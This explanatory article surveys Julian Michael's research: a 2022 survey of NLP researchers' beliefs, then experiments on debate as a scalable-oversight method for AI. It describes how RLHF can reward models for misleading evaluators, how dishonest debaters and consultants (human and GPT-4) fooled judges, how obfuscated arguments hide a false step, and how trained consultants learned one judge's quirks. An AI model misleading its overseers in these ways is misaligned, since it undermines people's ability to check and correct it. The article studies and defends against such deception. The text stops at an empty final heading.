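# Julian Michael on debate, scalable oversight and truthful AI

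## What did Julian Michael's field believe about AI in 2022, and what problem did he take up?

Julian Michael is an artificial intelligence researcher who studies how people can get true answers from AI systems more knowledgeable than they are. According to IQ.wiki's *Julian Michael*, he completed his doctorate in 2022 under Luke Zettlemoyer at the University of Washington, with a thesis on data-driven theories of language understanding. As a student he helped build GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of tests for comparing language models, which the online bibliography *Julian Michael* lists among his papers. From 2022 to 2024 he was a postdoctoral researcher in Samuel Bowman's group at New York University (NYU), where much of his work concerned AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He then headed the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) at Scale AI, a company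 that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. In mid-2025 he left for Meta, and his homepage lists AI safety, evaluation and alignment as his current work there.

In 2022, the year he finished his doctorate, Michael led a survey of his field, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle human language. Two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, had revived old arguments about machine intelligence, and ChatGPT was still months away.

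### The survey of 2022

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) set out to measure both what researchers in the field thought and what they thought their colleagues thought. They took the idea from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had surveyed their own profession because they suspected that its received wisdom rested on what most people think most people think. Misjudging colleagues' views can lead a young researcher to drop a good topic for fear that reviewers will scorn it, or to spend pages defending a view that nearly everyone already holds.

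The NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022, asked respondents whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with each of 32 statements. The scale had no midpoint because the team wanted people to work out which way they leaned, but those who could not judge could call the question ill-posed, say they didn't know enough, or decline to answer. After each group of statements, respondents completed the "meta" part, predicting what share of the field would agree with each statement by choosing one of five ranges, each twenty percentage points wide.

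The team wanted the views of active researchers, which it defined as people with at least two papers in the past three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Some 6,323 people fit that definition. The survey was completed by 480 people, including 327 active researchers, or about 5% of the target group. The percentages that follow cover only those 327, count weak agreement as agreement, and leave out people who took no side.

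Four of the statements dealt with large risks and with artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with the breadth of human ability. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% saw recent work on large models as a significant step towards it. Among those who thought AGI was important, 74% also saw progress towards it, compared with 37% of those who did not. Respondents knew that their colleagues disagreed on these points and predicted that roughly half would agree with the statements.

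Respondents agreed more widely about the possible consequences. 73% found it plausible that automation through AI would change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This included 23% of all respondents who disagreed that AGI should be a priority. 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely to hold this view.

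The 36% figure has drawn the most attention to the survey from people who worry about AI. It could include researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred as well as those who put it at one in two, because the question asked only whether a catastrophe was plausible. Several respondents said they would have agreed if the question had described something less severe than nuclear war, from which Michael and colleagues infer that 36% understates the number with serious concerns. Others rejected the idea that an AI system makes "decisions" at all. Most respondents (87%) expected future NLP research to do the world good on balance, and 23% of respondents held that view while also finding a catastrophe plausible.

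The term AGI raises a similar difficulty. The team deliberately left it undefined and told people to answer using whatever definition they thought the community should use. This avoided arguments over the definition, but two people who agreed with the statement on progress towards AGI may have meant quite different things by the term.

Forty-one percent of respondents favoured government regulation of NLP systems. The team intended the statement to cover any rules at all, but respondents wanted to know whether it covered research or only products, and whether general laws on privacy or energy counted. The figure therefore shows a reluctance to endorse regulation in the abstract and is little evidence of support for any particular law.

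### The misjudgment about scale

Respondents were most wrong about their colleagues' views on scale. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued that general methods that exploit more computing power end up beating methods that rely on human expertise. The survey included a strong version of this claim, which said that with the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did.

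| Statement, in short | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

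Some of that thirty-point gap may come from the way people guess. Respondents with no idea what their colleagues believe will tend to choose the middle range. The analysis counted each range as its midpoint, so if everyone did this, the average guess would be 50% whatever the true figure. Even perfect guesses would have averaged 10% on the scaling statement, because 17% falls in the lowest range. Michael and colleagues mention this bias towards the middle as a possible source of error, and it could explain much of the gap between guesses and actual answers across the table.

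Blind guessing does not account for all of the errors. Half of the respondents held that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Blind guesses would have nearly matched those figures, but respondents' actual predictions were 12 to 19 points too low. Respondents therefore overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale and underestimated their faith in the alternatives, which looks like a real misperception of the field. The team suspected that public discussion of the newest large models had given a false impression of what most researchers thought.

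Respondents could believe in large models without being among the 17%, because the statement covered *any* important problem and only techniques that already existed. Many of the 57% who saw progress must have thought that GPT-3 was a step towards AGI but that further steps would need new ideas. Later models combined greater size with new training methods, so their success does not settle the statement as worded. Another majority view looks more doubtful. Of the respondents, 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past fifty years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised the team even in 2022, because the most-cited systems that year did not seem to fit that description.

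The 327 respondents may not represent their field well. Of these, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and 8% were in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26%. This imbalance probably affected the results on AI progress. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, compared with 31% in Europe. People who held that view were also more likely to see progress towards AGI, so with fewer Americans and more Europeans in the sample, the share who saw such progress might have been below 57%. It is hard to guess how more answers from China or India would have changed it.

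Academics made up 73% of the sample. They disagreed with industry researchers on some questions, most of all on whether private firms have too much influence over the field (82% of academics agreed, compared with 58% in industry). Some 37% of respondents were recruited through Twitter, and about three quarters used it to follow or discuss research. Michael and colleagues acknowledge the bias but say it matters less here than in most surveys, because they were asking about researchers' impressions of one another, and researchers form some of those impressions on Twitter.

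None of this is likely to overturn the result on scale. If 47% of the field had really agreed with the scaling statement, the sample would show 17% only if supporters were less than a quarter as likely as opponents to take part. The figures on AGI and catastrophe have no such margin and could plausibly be off by a few points either way.

### Newer surveys

These numbers are from the spring of 2022. Later surveys used different questions and respondents, so they cannot be combined with Michael's to show a trend, but they give a sense of how expert opinion has changed since.

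The largest survey covered 2,778 AI researchers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites its finding that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to consequences as serious as human extinction. The range reflects different wordings of the question. A stated probability is more informative than the word "plausible", and a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction is a graver belief than the 2022 statement required. Worry on this scale was evidently not limited to language researchers or to the people Michael's team reached.

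*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the median estimate from a 2023 survey of researchers as a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The term means, roughly, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The review also covers a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2025, whose median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". This is similar to the view of the 73% who had found a new Industrial Revolution plausible, but it is a forecast rather than a judgment about what is possible.

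The same panel disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81% and another quarter only 30%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI experts have no track record in predicting AGI and that their answers change substantially with the framing of the question. Such surveys are better evidence of what researchers take seriously than of what will happen.

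### The problem of oversight

At NYU, Michael took up the problem of how people might check the work of an AI system more capable than they are. None of the 32 statements in the 2022 survey was about this.

The problem arises from the way developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the first so that its answers earn high predicted scores. The method has been very successful at making models helpful and polite. But it trains them only to win raters' approval, which follows the truth only as far as raters can recognise it.

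Suppose raters compare two answers to a chemistry question they do not understand. If they choose at random, their errors roughly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, and the few raters who know some chemistry shift the overall result towards the correct answer. But if they tend to prefer the answer that sounds more fluent and confident, the errors add up, and training pushes the model to sound that way whether or not it is right. A model that gets better at earning approval may also get better at hiding its mistakes. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Michael (2024) called it "well documented" that RLHF can give models an incentive to mislead their evaluators.

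More careful raters help only if they are able to judge the work. Michael's example in the talk is a long report on public policy or on a scientific experiment. A person who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so cannot give the feedback needed to improve the next one. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to give an AI system reliable feedback on work that its supervisor can neither do nor check unaided. Nearly every proposal has the supervisor use AI to help, but that AI may be no more trustworthy than the system it helps to check.

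In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a method called debate to address this problem. Two copies of the same model argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge who knows less than either decides which made the better case. The debaters don't need to be honest by nature, because rewarding the winner gives each a reason to expose the other's errors, and both are equally able to find them.

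The scheme depends on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, one of them false. The judge may be unable to check all twenty, but an opponent who knows which step is false can point to it, so the judge has only that step to examine. If the liar defends it with another falsehood, the opponent can attack that too, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. An honest debater does not face this danger, because the opponent has no real fault to find. When the premise holds, telling the truth is the best strategy for winning, so training a model to win makes it more truthful.

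The premise is not guaranteed to hold. A false claim may be simple and attractive while its refutation is long and technical. The flaw may depend on a judgement that no quotation or calculation can settle, or a skilled speaker may bury a sound objection under a dozen unsound ones. When a listener at the 2024 talk asked whether rewarding good debaters would also reward manipulation, Michael called this a common worry and replied that the method has to rely on the other debater to point the manipulation out. He added that judges could set rules of engagement and refuse to credit a debater who was plainly not arguing in good faith. Relying on the other debater restates the premise, but the rules would give the judge some protection against bad faith that the judge can recognise.

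Michael wants judges who have heard a debate to be more accurate than they could have been alone. He also wants them to be calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Confident errors do the most harm. When a judge picks the wrong answer but reports being nearly undecided, the harm is limited because a sensible user will not act on the verdict.

Researchers need experiments to find out whether debate delivers either, but these are hard to design. Debate is meant for questions whose answers the supervisors cannot check, and on those questions an experimenter cannot tell whether the judges were right.

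The usual solution is *sandwiching*. Experimenters choose questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot. They give the non-experts an AI and a method of oversight such as debate, keep the experts' answers hidden, and measure how much closer the method brings the non-experts to the experts' level. In the talk, Michael said he hopes to infer that if a method raises a layperson to the standard of an expert, an expert using it might reach reliable answers beyond any unaided human standard. This is an extrapolation, because a sandwiching experiment can show that a method closes a known gap between two groups of people, but not that it would close a gap between the best people and something better.

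Good test material is also hard to find, since real experts are expensive and their field must have answers that nobody disputes. Researchers have therefore often tested debate with questions about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, as Michael's own experiment with human debaters did. The debaters have read the story and may quote from it, but the judge has not read it. These tests are cheap to repeat and the correct answers are known, but the judge lacks only access to the story, not expertise. Most judges could answer the question themselves after an hour with the story, while a layperson could not learn to check a proof in quantum chemistry in an hour of reading.

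To get closer to that second kind of gap, Michael helped make GPQA (2023), a set of graduate-level science questions written to be "Google-proof", meaning hard for a clever outsider even with a search engine. On his homepage he describes it as part of an effort to find harder tests for scalable oversight.

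## Can debate help a judge who cannot check the facts?

In Michael's first test of debate, people stood in for future AI systems that would argue better than the models of 2023. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates on the NYU debate team and six members of the research team.

The questions were about old science fiction stories and came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset built on long texts. The team kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that everyone with unlimited time got right. It also dropped questions that a sentence or two could settle. Judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

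### How a debate ran

The judge first gave a probability for each of two answers. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and both wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop. A speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotes, so the judge knew the words were in the story but not whether the debater had used them fairly. It also held back each pair of speeches until both were ready, because the debater defending the wrong answer tended to take longer.

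On each turn the judge could question the debaters and had to restate the probabilities. The judge's final score was

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge put on the correct answer at the end and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The team ranked judges by their average score but paid them by the hour. Without the charge of 0.05, a judge could have prolonged the debate until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

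Suppose a judge stops at 80% after two extra rounds. The score is about −0.42 if the favoured answer is right and −2.42 if it is wrong. A judge who says 50% at the start and leaves scores −1 either way. If the judge's 80% answers are right 80% of the time, they average −0.82, which is better than leaving at the start. If they are right only 70% of the time, they average −1.02, which is slightly worse. Judges therefore do best by reporting exactly what they believe, and confident mistakes lower their scores sharply.

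For comparison, the team used *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who is equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge gets as much material as in a debate.

Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst-case variant of RLHF. An RLHF rater also hears from one expert with no opponent, but training produces any dishonesty by accident. Consultancy deliberately makes the expert dishonest in half of all cases, probably far more often than an ordinary chatbot would be.

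### The results

Between February and August 2023 the team collected 413 sessions. GPT-4 did the arguing in some of them, but the judges were always human.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

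The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but there was no detectable difference between the two with GPT-4. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, so the team used the debaters' ratings of the questions to estimate the highest accuracy a judge could expect, about 92.5%. Judges had to work out which answer the question's writer had in mind, whereas the answer to a real user's ambiguous question would depend on what the user wanted to know. With human debate, judges' accuracy was about four fifths of the way from chance to the 92.5% ceiling, although the debates revealed only 3.5% of the average story.

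Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. With no opponent to contradict them, they could leave out the passage that settled the question or, if a judge asked for contrary evidence, say the story contained none.

The average scores look worse than the accuracies. Only human debate averaged above −1, the score for treating every question as a coin flip. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the scores of judges in human consultancies by at most 0.20 on average, so without it they would still have averaged −1.04 or lower. These judges picked the right answer 74% of the time, and if they had reported 74% confidence in their answer in every session, they would have scored about −0.83 before the penalty. Their confident errors lowered their scores enough to cancel out what they had learned. Judges in debates were better calibrated but still overconfident. When they reported at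 least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time.

One weakness of the experiment is that the four conditions did not run at the same time. The team introduced consultancy only in June and the GPT-4 debaters in July, and participants came and went in between. Debate still beat consultancy in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between judges, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.0487). The model could not adjust for practice, and by the summer participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. The experiment had 250 human sessions and 19 participants, so the gap could easily be smaller in a replication.

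In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate in two experiments with QuALITY questions. Their debates ended after one or two turns, and their judges could skim the story for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suspect that their own debaters had more reason to avoid lying because the judge could always ask for another round.

### Would better debaters help?

Debate can supervise systems more capable than today's only if it keeps working as the debaters improve. Michael and colleagues expect it to work better with stronger debaters. They note that replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. But neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result, and GPT-4's weaknesses as a debater were unusual. It kept repeating quotes it had already used, and it lied so badly that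 judges of its consultancies did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Its training to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at lying.

The team also examined every human session that the judge got wrong and tagged the causes, often more than one per session. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence that a better debater might have found. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which would be even harder with a more skilful liar. Each percentage is based on about 25 sessions, so the 46% is only about eleven debates.

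More skilful debaters would not prevent all the errors. In 38% of the mistaken debates, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. In a third of them, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply. Requiring one more round in those cases would be a simple fix.

The error analysis is also one-sided because it covers only the debates that judges got wrong. If a judge reached the right answer because the liar overlooked a good argument, the debate counts as a success and nobody looked for the missed argument. Better debaters would make fewer mistakes on both sides, and these data cannot show whether the honest debaters' mistakes or the liars' mistakes matter more. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that liars may have strong strategies that their debaters never discovered.

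A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), compared oversight in four games, including debate. For a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four games as that system grew stronger. If the same holds for human judges, debate could remain the best method available while becoming less reliable.

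### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Consultancy may be a poor standard of comparison. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that debate beating consultancy shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. They instead measure how much an expert gains by telling the truth. Their measure is the logarithm of the probability a judge gives to an expert's answer when the expert defends the truth, minus the logarithm of that probability when the expert defends a falsehood. If a judge believes a truthful expert with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

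The 2023 figures allow a rough version of this test. Dishonest consultants persuaded judges 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, the honest ones must have succeeded about 88% of the time to bring overall accuracy to 74%, which is about 48 percentage points more often than the dishonest ones. In debate, the honest side won 84% of the time and the dishonest side 16%, a difference of 68 points. Honesty was therefore a bigger advantage in debate, even though judges were slightly more likely to believe an honest consultant than an honest debater.

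Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same ordering in a small trial that used 100 school mathematics problems, with the model GPT-4o-mini as judge. Debate gave experts the strongest incentive to be truthful, and the incentive grew as the debaters became more persuasive, as Michael would predict. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone.

Real AI assistants also differ from consultants in being right most of the time, so a judge can do fairly well just by believing them. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants each answered four hard questions on medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult a chatbot that was right on three of the four questions, and half the participants first read its arguments for both sides. Participants averaged 71%, below the 75% they would have got by copying the chatbot's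 answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

Neither side rebutted the other, so this was not a full debate, but it does suggest a harder test than the one in 2023. To be useful with current models, debate has to help judges do better than they would by simply trusting a system that is usually right, which means catching the cases where the system is wrong.

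### Arguments that hide their flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a more basic difficulty, which they found in debates about physics problems. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many plausible steps, so that both debaters knew the conclusion was false but neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments*. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere, and a liar could say the same about a long argument that was sound. Obfuscated arguments cast doubt on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

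*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A liar who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and assert that each range contains no factors. At least one of these assertions is false, but the opponent cannot tell which without factoring the number.

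Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. The questions depended on passages that a diligent debater could find and quote, so the result offers little reassurance about long scientific or mathematical arguments. They hope that a judge who cannot follow an argument will report a probability near 50%, so that debate is at worst uninformative. This requires good calibration, which their judges lacked when they felt most certain.

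Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, and his colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that part up in turn. This continues until the parts are small enough for a human to judge. The prover scores more the further off the estimates are, but only if it gets the direction of the error right.

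A prover gains almost nothing from a flaw that it cannot locate itself. If one part in ten is false and neither debater knows which, the estimator can give every part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth. If the prover hides the flaw among ten smaller parts in the next round, the error shrinks to about a hundredth.

But an estimator can also defeat a sound argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. The new rules protect an honest prover only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that when each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn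 it, so ρ is 4. For a proof with twenty indispensable steps, ρ is 20, so the proof could have a 20% chance of failing even if each step is 99% certain. The larger ρ is, the smaller the reward an honest prover can count on.

The protocol therefore tends to reject delicate arguments, including correct ones. Its guarantee is a mathematical result that also assumes an honest prover can answer every part correctly. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability, and three of the authors have since repaired it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not tested the method with real debaters, so it is unclear how many of the arguments people care about are stable enough.

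### Lessons from the courts

Courts in common-law countries have long relied on opposing advocates, and critics have documented many failures of this system. The more skilful lawyer may win regardless of the facts. Prosecutors often have more money than the defence and better access to police and laboratories. Lawyers may keep evidence secret to surprise the other side, and trials are so costly that many defendants accept a plea bargain instead.

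Michael and colleagues reply that AI debate can avoid some of this. The same model can argue both sides, which removes differences in skill and resources between the debaters, and automated debates can run for much longer than a trial. They also consider the inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate investigates the case. This doesn't solve the problem for AI, because it requires a system that people can trust to investigate neutrally, which is what researchers are trying to build.

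Even when both debaters are equally skilled, the one defending a falsehood has an advantage if it fits what the judge already believes. The 2023 experiment could not reveal this because the debates were about the plots of obscure stories, and the judges had no prior beliefs about those.

### Judges with opinions

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people who did have prior beliefs. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and the imaging of black holes. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had yet built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the basic experiment, participants chose between two more specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude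 Opus 4.5, and chose again.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not raise accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. These figures come from the 92 people in the basic debate condition and the 80 in the consultancy condition. The rest of the 507 participants took part in variants such as group deliberation.

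After the debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. So having an opponent helped mainly by keeping people who were already right from being misled.

Final accuracy was still low. Of the 92 debate judges, 53 ended with the right answer, when guessing would have produced about 46. Accuracy among those who started with the false general belief rose from 20% to 44%. The debaters had no source text from which to give verified quotes, which may explain much of the gap between these results and the 84% accuracy of 2023. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

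Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training and had less to learn from a debate than people did. The team also instructed some judges to hold the false general belief. With that instruction, debate cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 17% to 6% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. Such differences matter for Michael's plan to train debaters by rewarding them for convincing an AI judge.

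## Does training models to win debates make their judge more accurate?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method, so its value depends on what models learn when they are trained to win. This training takes far more verdicts than people can give. Michael's experiment with human judges produced 413 sessions in about six months, whereas the first training run to make a judge more accurate needed about 20,000 verdicts. An AI therefore has to replace the human judge, and debaters may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of arguing better.

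### Early tests without training

Researchers first approximated training by having models write several versions of each speech and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this method. Its questions came from QuALITY, as in Michael's experiment, and the judge again could not read the story. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, while human judges were right 88% and 78% of the time. AI judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive.

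The AI judge's tendency to agree with the consultant is a simpler explanation for the consultancy result than clever lying. Michael pointed out in his 2024 talk that the judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Half the consultants defend a wrong answer, so a judge that always agrees with them scores exactly 50%.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to a summary by Carro and colleagues.

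### How the self-play training worked

Michael's group then trained models to debate. The only earlier attempt to do this for oversight, by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic in 2023, had not made judges significantly more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first retrained the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, whose public version gave overconfident verdicts and sided with consultants 72% of the time. They trained it on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the two earlier QuALITY experiments to match the human judges' verdicts and confidence levels. About a tenth of those verdicts were wrong, but the retrained judge was more accurate and much better calibrated than the public version.

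The debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, that could read a whole story at once. It first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier debates, about a fifth by people and the rest by GPT-4 Turbo. Then it practised by debating a copy of itself (self-play). Each side wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both.

In each practice debate, the team randomly chose one side to learn, and that side wrote two alternative speeches at every turn instead of one. It wrote two openings and then two alternative second speeches for each opening, which made four complete debates for the judge to score.

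A speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in the answer it defended. Each second speech appeared in only one of the four debates, but each opening appeared in two, so an opening's reward was the average confidence across its two debates. For example, if the judge's confidence is 90% and 70% in the two debates that follow one opening, and 70% and 50% in the two that follow the other, the openings' rewards are 0.8 and 0.6.

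To train on these scores, the team adapted *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of texts of which one is better. DPO measures how far the model has shifted towards the first text and away from the second, compared with a frozen copy from before this stage of training:

*P* = σ(β[log(π(1)/π₀(1)) − log(π(2)/π₀(2))])

π(1) and π₀(1) are the probabilities that the model and the frozen copy give to the first text, and π(2) and π₀(2) are the same probabilities for the second. The constant β, set to 0.5, limits how far the model drifts from the copy. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, so *P* acts as the model's preference for the first text.

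Ordinary DPO pushes *P* towards 1 whenever the first text is the better one. It records only a win, so rewards of 0.61 and 0.60 count the same as rewards of 0.99 and 0.01. Arnesen and colleagues replaced the 1 with a graded target:

target = σ(7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give σ(1.4), or about 0.80, while rewards of 0.61 and 0.60 give only 0.52, which is hardly a preference at all. With a target of 0.80, the pressure stops once the model's odds of writing the first speech rather than the second have grown about sixteenfold. Under ordinary DPO it never quite stops. In an early trial, all three graded versions that the team tried beat ordinary DPO.

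The team also added a small imitation term, which trains the model to make the better speech more likely. The DPO formula depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two speeches, so without this term a model could satisfy it just by making the worse one less likely.

### What the judge gained

On 433 test questions, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% before self-play to 67% at the end. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although the training did not reward the debaters for helping the judge find the truth. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end, but its accuracy did not improve.

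Arnesen and colleagues also added two stronger forms of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. All three forms used the same trained consultants and differed only in what the judge read. The accuracies below are averages over all of training.

| Format | What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant defending one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose scores the team averaged | 72% |
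| Double consultancy | A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who could read and answer each other's openings | 77% |

The step from single to ensembled consultancy shows the value of evidence for both answers, and it also cancels any general tendency of the judge to believe or doubt whoever is speaking. The step from ensembled to double consultancy shows the value of comparing the two cases directly. These two steps account for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate, and neither requires the speakers to respond to each other. This supports the objection by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues that beating ordinary consultancy mostly shows the benefit of hearing both sides.

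The last two points could come from debaters refuting each other or from their having trained against an opponent. To separate these explanations, the team trained models for debates with one speech each and no replies. Judges were as accurate with these as with the longer debates, so debaters either didn't address the other side's arguments in their replies or made no difference to the judge by doing so. With one speech each, debate and double consultancy also look identical to the judge and differ only in how the speakers trained. Judges began equally accurate with both, but from halfway through training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant.

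Training against an opponent seems to have changed how the models argued. The debater nearly doubled the number of words it quoted from the story. The consultant reduced its quoting by 70%, though that trend was barely significant. By the end, 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speeches repeated its first. The debaters' win rates with the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with a different, untrained judge, GPT-4o. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

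Quoting more evidence is enough when a passage can settle the question. But the original argument for debate depended on debaters refuting each other, and the experiment gives no evidence that trained debaters can find the false step in a long argument.

It was also a weak test of supervising a stronger system. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was far more capable than the debater, Llama 3 8B, and lacked only the story. Before self-play training, the debater chose the correct answer 66% of the time when the team let it pick which one to defend. The judge therefore did better with debate than it would have by trusting the debater, but much of that gain could reflect the judge's superior reasoning.

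### Michael's assessment in 2024

In October 2024, a month after the paper appeared, Michael said that debate could make a supervisor more accurate, but that the aim was to make the models themselves more accurate, which researchers had not yet done. The self-play experiment could not have achieved that aim, because each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and so learned to argue well for either side.

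He also noted that the DeepMind team had found no benefit from debate on GPQA, the science test he had helped write, or on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. He thought models were still not very good at debating or judging. He expected debate to need many human judges and the kind of investment companies had already made in RLHF. Researchers also had to work out how a judge's choice could still improve the model when both answers were wrong.

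### Training models to give better answers

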